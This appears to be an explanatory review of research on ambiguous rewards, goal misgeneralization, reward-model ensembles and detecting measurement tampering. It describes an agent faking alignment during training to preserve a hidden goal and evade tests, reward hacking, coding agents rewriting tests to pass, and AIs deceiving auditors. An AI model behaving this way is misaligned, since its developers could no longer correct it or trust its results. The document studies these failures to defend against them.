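| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond | Value of first goal | Value of second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | none |
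| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

In the second row, retraining adds the new goal without weakening the old one. In the third, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 from its colour after the first stage. Retraining adds the missing 0.5, split equally between red and the cross shape, which also raises the value of the red diamond. The agent ends up preferring the red diamond, the object the designer wanted to replace.

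The real model picked the preferred object in 87.71 percent of clear cases, and in 79.03 percent when Brown and Young ignored the chance of reaching neither object. They also measured how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last training stage scored 0.204, which is good evidence that the earlier stage helps determine the final goal. A version that used both stages but ignored their order scored 0.153, so order matters little on average, although it had strong effects when the two goals shared a feature.

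The model also worked on two-stage agents when its constants were fitted only to one-stage agents, scoring 0.185 against 0.378 for equal probabilities. But each agent came from a single random seed, and all shared one network design, training algorithm and kind of maze. The model adds up features, which suits goals that consist of a colour and a shape, but a goal like "take the coin" may not divide into features as easily.

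### Correcting a goal by retraining

These results suggest that a little extra training may not correct a goal. In the mazes, the old goals persisted through a second stage of training as long as the first. ACE's retraining was far shorter, so a remaining tendency to move right could explain some of the coins its agent missed.

In most of the maze results above, the old goal object was missing from the second stage, so the agent lost no reward by still wanting it. CoinRun is more favorable because the wall is in every level, and running to it earns nothing under the coin reward. In Brown and Young's equations, when the maze contains an unrewarded object, each update while the agent is still learning lowers the value of the features that only this object has. The decrease is larger when the agent is more likely to go for the object.

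A designer should therefore put the old proxy into the retraining levels and give no reward for it. This requires knowing what the old proxy was. Training several reward hypotheses helps here more than training a single reward model, because the hypothesis the person rejected may well describe the old proxy.

A designer could also discard the old policy and train a new one from scratch on the chosen reward. This would take far more training, but no earlier goal could persist. Persistence might help if the right goal came first. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses more if the cross was in the first goal than if it was in the second. Levels that separate the intended goal from its proxies may therefore help more at the start of training than at the end, though Brown and Young did not test this with ambiguous rewards.

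### Would a capable agent settle the ambiguity itself?

This effort might be unnecessary for the most capable systems. One reader of the 2023 ACE announcement argued at length in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* that any AI able to do science would notice the two hypotheses, and then experiment or ask. Scientists constantly use models that hold only within limits. Chemists, for instance, rarely calculate from quantum physics because the calculations are too hard.

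An AI that does science has to consider several hypotheses at once, find cheap and safe experiments that distinguish them, and be cautious where its models may no longer be accurate. If it applied the same skills to human preferences, it would avoid outcomes its model of those preferences didn't cover, and it would have a reason to improve the model.

The argument is weaker on whether the agent could find the right goal by experimenting than on whether it would notice that several goals are possible. The reader's first suggestion was to try each goal, but the agent would learn nothing from this without rewards in the altered levels. It would have to ask a person or consult some other record of what people want.

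The larger gap is between knowing the intended goal and pursuing it. The reader's essay covers only "value learners", which try to learn what people prefer and act on their current understanding of it. For an AI that can do science and has a fixed, hand-written goal, the reader predicts "Doom". An agent that has learned to want the wall is closer to the fixed-goal AI, except that training, not a person, fixed its goal. The reader also knows of no way to get all the necessary skills from a neural network trained by current methods alone.

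Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways an agent can come to represent its reward. Training can shape the agent's objective until it matches the reward, or the agent can learn about the reward as a fact about the world while its objective stays the same. They use evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but when people discovered this through science, few made it their goal, and some choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy would not hold up under close scrutiny, but humans are still a real example of capable agents that learned what they had been selected for and kept their existing goals.

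The reader's argument does work for an agent whose goal is to do whatever its designers intended, since the ambiguity is then a factual question about what they intended. Hubinger and colleagues call a related case corrigible alignment, in which the agent's objective "points to" its own model of the reward. But someone would have to train that objective into the agent, and agents with many other objectives could get the same reward in training.

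The reader conceded that an AI that could not handle such ambiguity might still be dangerous if it had superhuman powers of persuasion or control of weapons.

### An agent that behaves well for its own reasons

An agent that understands its training could pursue the intended goal during training to protect a different one, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, the agent is rewarded for reaching corner A of a small grid, but it wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its goal with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two, its goal stays the same, and it can go to B in the other three.

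More training would not change the agent's choice. However many training episodes there are, waiting is better for this agent as long as more than one episode follows them. The example assumes that the agent knows all these rules. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for such behaviour:

- The agent's goal extends beyond the next change that training makes to it.
- The agent knows that training selects for a particular objective, and has some idea what it is.
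- The agent expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

They stress that these conditions can be possible without being likely. They are unsure when training would produce a goal of the first kind, and think it most plausible for tasks that require planning across episodes. A small game-playing agent presumably meets none of the conditions. The idea was a thought experiment in 2019, and researchers have since looked for similar behaviour in language models.

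If an agent did meet the conditions, choosing the right reward hypothesis would not reveal its goal. It would behave the same way during training whether it wanted A, B or something else, because earning the reward protects any of those goals. After a person picked the right hypothesis, the retrained agent would pass every test it recognized as a test, even if it had the wrong goal. If the agent learned which hypothesis the person picked, it would also have a better idea of what to imitate.

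More varied training levels would help only if the agent could not tell them from real use. The minimax regret guarantee covers every level the designer can construct, and this agent would behave well in any of them that it believed was training. Hubinger and colleagues also consider drawing training situations from a very wide range, chosen to expose wrong goals. For every goal that training reaches more easily than the intended one, these situations would have to include one where the two goals conflict. If simpler goals are easier to reach, the number of such goals grows exponentially with the complexity of the intended goal. For example, there are about 1,000 possible descriptions shorter than 10 bits, and about a million shorter than 20 bits.

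Once such an agent earns the full reward, training has little left to correct, so Hubinger and colleagues expect its goal to stay fixed apart from random drift. As one precaution, they suggest limiting what the agent can learn about its own training, but they doubt that this is practical for systems that need broad data. For example, an AI that forecasts technology stocks might learn about its own situation from data on current AI.

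They also suggest selecting networks by their internal workings as well as their behaviour. In 2019 they thought the tools for looking inside networks were not good enough for this. They also worried that the process searching for a hidden goal might have to be better at finding it than the agent was at hiding it.

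## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

Only parts of these methods have carried over so far. Researchers train ensembles of reward models for language models, and they have used ACE and DivDis to tell real successes from faked ones in text and code. The closest experiments do not go as far as the ACE experiment in CoinRun, in which a person picked a reward hypothesis and an agent was retrained on it.

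### What CoinRun leaves out

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads an instruction, plans steps and carries them out, for instance by writing and running code. If developers train one on tasks such as "fix this function so that the tests pass", the training record fits the goal of writing correct code, but it also fits the goals of passing tests, satisfying a reviewer, or producing code that looks like earlier accepted answers. The CoinRun researchers knew of one ambiguity, and two heads could cover it. Nobody can list all the ambiguities in "be a good programmer", so any choice of how many heads to train is a guess.

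Unlabelled data are also harder to get for language-model agents. ACE's altered levels could be collected in advance, but an agent's tasks depend on what its users ask for. Training also changes the text the agent produces, so a sample collected before training may not resemble what it writes afterwards.

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people test AI systems. Unlike a CoinRun agent, which has no concept of a test, it may therefore recognize one and behave differently during it, like the training-aware agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined.

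On the other hand, a designer can tell a language model the goal in words, give reasons and answer questions. Instructions helped Hwang and colleagues work out what a person wanted from a robot arm. But an instruction settles the goal only for a model that follows instructions even when they make the task harder to finish. If no training task contained such an instruction, "do what the instruction says" and "finish the task" earned the same reward throughout training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this goal-environment ambiguity. The model may then ignore an instruction not to touch the tests, just as an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level may run past a coin placed in the middle.

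### Five reward models instead of one

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones people compared. With enough training against it, the language model finds bad answers that score well, much as Tien and colleagues' robot policies found bad behavior that scored well. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. An ensemble of reward models might prevent it if an answer that exploits one model's mistake scores poorly on the others.

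Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They needed a known true reward, so they replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and used its choices as labels. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels, because people who compare answers disagree about that often. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, starting from the same pretrained language model. The five differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data.

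They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows the result of each rule for three invented answers, using half the variance in the third rule.

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
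| Fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the answer that fools one model above the honest answer, but the two cautious rules do not. All three rules rank the answer that fools every model above the honest one.

In one experiment, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent over the average single reward model, and by about 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate it, which noticeably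 hurt performance.

These gains are large, but the gold model is also a neural network. If it shared a mistake with the five reward models, the experiment would count that mistake as correct.

### Reward models that share a mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used comparisons made by people and reached a more mixed conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

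The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, predicted people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4 percent of the time, with a spread of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made them disagree more. So the comparisons did not fully determine the reward, just as the CoinRun levels did not, and accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal this.

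The team then chose summaries using a single reward model, five models that differed only in their fine-tuning, or five that also differed in their pretraining. The chosen summary beat the original language model's summary for 85.3, 87.3 and 90 percent of prompts respectively. Varying the fine-tuning removed about a seventh of the failures, and varying the pretraining as well removed about a third. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so all three figures are probably too high. Judging with a separate language model revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

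Combining scores also requires a common zero point. A reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to both doesn't change the prediction. This is a simple case of partial identifiability. Suppose model A gives two answers 1 and 0, and model B gives them 10 and 13. Taking the lowest score for each answer gives 1 and 0, so the first answer wins and B's stronger preference for the second has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. If the sums were exactly zero, A's scores would be 0.5 and −0.5 and B's would be −1.5 and 1.5. The lowest scores would then be −1.5 and −0.5, and the second answer would win.

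No such correction helps when all the models make the same mistake. The researchers found five habits that the ensembles failed to prevent:

- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8 percent of the answers in the comparisons were lists.
- Summaries trained on people's preferences doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied passages from the original that were twice as long.
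- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers.

Ensembles are good at showing uncertainty about borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose five reward models have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters in a summary. They all favor longer summaries and disagree only about how much. Two cautious rules, using the lowest score and using the mean minus half the variance, would both reward a lot of padding. The lowest score rises by 0.8 points per 100 extra characters without limit, and the mean minus half the variance rises until the summary has 5,000 extra characters.

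The ensemble members differ only by chance, as did the image classifiers that all learned the background. A diversity term could push one member to score the trained model's new answers differently. Lists were about as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, so a reward model that gave no credit for lists would probably have fitted the comparisons just as well. Testing whether DivDis or ACE could find such a model seems to need fairly few resources, but researchers would have to collect the unlabelled answers again as the language model changed.

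### Reward ensembles since 2023

Much of the later work reduces the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses several one-layer heads on one shared language model and takes the lowest score. It has the same architecture as DivDis but lacks the loss term that makes the heads differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of one-layer heads. This fits the finding of Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members share less of their training.

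*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as still the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Ensemble members typically differ in their random seeds and sometimes in which examples they train on. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) considers ensembles too computationally demanding to run during the reinforcement learning of large models, and proposes a single model that also estimates how uncertain each score is. The method has statistical guarantees, but guarantees of this type usually assume that new data resemble the old, an assumption that reinforcement learning tends to break.

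Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules in the table are versions of one formula,

r̃ = −β ln E[ e^(−r/β) ],

where E averages over the possible rewards r for an answer and β controls the caution. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. For the answer that fools one model, the formula gives 1.82 when β = 10, 1.22 when β = 1 and 1.02 when β = 0.1. Subtracting half the variance approximates the case β = 1. The approximation works only when the scores are close together, which is why it gave 0 in the table, below every individual score. For the answer that fools all five models, the formula gives 3 whatever the value of β, so tuning the caution cannot fix a shared mistake.

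*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports the largest improvement, a 93.6 percent reduction in reward hacking, but in small grid worlds, not in language models. Its method lowers the reward wherever an ensemble disagrees or people's ratings vary widely.

Cautious early training can also increase reward hacking later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that this can happen when a language model is first trained on stored comparisons while being held close to its original behaviour, then trained against a live reward model. People usually assume the first stage makes the second safer. The study measured uncertainty with three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on a different resample of the data. The same three models supplied the reward, so a mistake common to all of them would have raised the reward without raising the uncertainty.

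### Telling a real outcome from a faked one

All the reward models may wrongly give an answer a high score even though the language model that wrote it has the information to recognize its flaws. A theorem cited in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives some reason to expect the language model to have this information. Under the theorem, an agent that stays capable across many changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. If an agent has faked a result and represents this internally, a probe (a classifier that reads the agent's internal features) might detect the fake.

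*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced four text datasets for testing whether methods can detect measurement tampering. Daniels and colleagues later tested ACE on two of them. In the simplest dataset, short programs act on a virtual vault that starts with a diamond in it, and three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In a fake success, a robber's code removes the diamond, but all three measurements still pass because other code leaves a rock as hard as a diamond and overwrites the shine and description checks.

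The trusted part of the training data, where the outcome and its measurements always agree, has 5,000 programs. The untrusted part has 20,000 programs, which are more complicated. Of these, 40 percent are real successes, 10 percent are fake ones, and 15 percent have measurements that contradict one another.

One baseline fits a probe to the trusted examples and relies on inductive bias for the rest, so it directly tests how a language model generalizes from labels with two meanings. On stories about an AI with a profit target, these probes had an AUC significantly below 0.5, meaning they usually ranked fake successes above real ones. The features that predicted success in the simple stories were more common in the fake successes than in the real ones.

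The best method on the stories uses the contradictions:

1. Train the language model to predict every measurement, on trusted and untrusted examples alike.
2. Collect the untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another. There are 3,000 of these in the diamond data.
3. Train a probe to distinguish them from the trusted examples.
4. Apply the probe to examples in which every measurement is positive. A high score suggests tampering.

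This works if failed attempts at tampering resemble successful ones inside the network.

| Collection | A fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone but all three checks are positive | Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | The AI misses its profit target and deceives the auditor | The tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
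| Text properties | Unrelated edits give a text the features that the measurements look for | The tampering probe beat the baselines but was well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | No method clearly improved on the baselines |

The ceiling is a probe trained on the true answers. Failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the last two collections, which may explain the weaker results. The weaker results are a concern because the program tests are the collection closest to a problem developers already face.

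ACE doesn't need contradictory measurements. Daniels and colleagues used it to train one head to predict "good outcome" and the other "bad outcome" on the untrusted examples where the heads already disagreed most. Tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, so the head that predicts "bad outcome" must be the one that tracks the real outcome. This removes the need for a person to choose between the heads, which CoinRun required.

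The tampering probe beat ACE on the stories, but its score on them rose from 0.86 in the Redwood paper to 0.961 when Daniels and colleagues reran it. They suspect random differences in training, so small gaps between methods across the two papers mean little. They also note that the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones throughout, so two heads could disagree because an example is unfamiliar rather than because of tampering.

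An AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real successes. In the diamond training data, one in five apparent successes is a fake, so among 10,000 of them the detector would catch 1,800 fakes and flag 400 real successes. If only one in a thousand of a deployed agent's apparent successes were fake, the detector would catch 9 fakes and flag about 500 real successes among the same number.

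The biggest limitation is that the data were fixed. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering themselves, and no agent was trying to avoid detection. They suggest testing the probes against agents trained to evade them. For the program collection, they also included the test cases in the input, as if the model already knew how people would test it. In 2023 they thought such knowledge was very unlikely for models of the time but possible for much more powerful ones.

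Redwood's researchers still see detecting measurement tampering as a good place to start. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* calls it probably the most important and tractable case of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Developers could use a reliable detector to train the AI not to tamper. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that tampering detection is more likely to work than training a strong model with a weaker model's labels in general, because it is a narrower problem.

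### Was the goal ambiguous or the reward wrong?

An agent that oversteps its instructions may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, or it may have learned exactly the goal that a flawed reward reinforced. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the second case goal misspecification.

A coding agent might make its tests pass by rewriting them. If it could do this in training and the reward counted passing tests, the reward was wrong. If the tests were locked in training and infallible reviewers rewarded only correct code, the reward was right, but an agent that wanted correct code and one that wanted passing tests could both have earned it. A developer could often tell the two cases apart by replaying the behaviour in the training environment and checking whether it earns a reward. People outside the company usually can't, because they have neither the environment nor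 the reward.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can be present at once, and either is enough to produce a misaligned agent. For example, the tests might be locked during training while the reward is based on how many tests pass. The training data then fit both goals, and the agent would also have been rewarded for rewriting the tests if it had been able to.

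The distinction determines whether training several reward hypotheses can help, because every hypothesis has to fit the labels. In the diamond data, 2,000 of the 25,000 training programs are fake successes. If the designer labelled every program by its measurements, a head that tracked the diamond would get at least 8 percent of the labels wrong, while one that tracked the measurements would fit them all. Training would therefore remove the hypothesis the designer wanted. ACE avoids this by taking its labels only from the trusted programs. Developers of a language-model agent could do the same only if they knew which parts of its training record had correct rewards.

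The methods would also need people who can judge the hypotheses. In an experiment described in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but not better at producing correct ones. If a reward hypothesis favoured convincing answers, its highest-scoring examples would be the ones most likely to mislead the person choosing between hypotheses.
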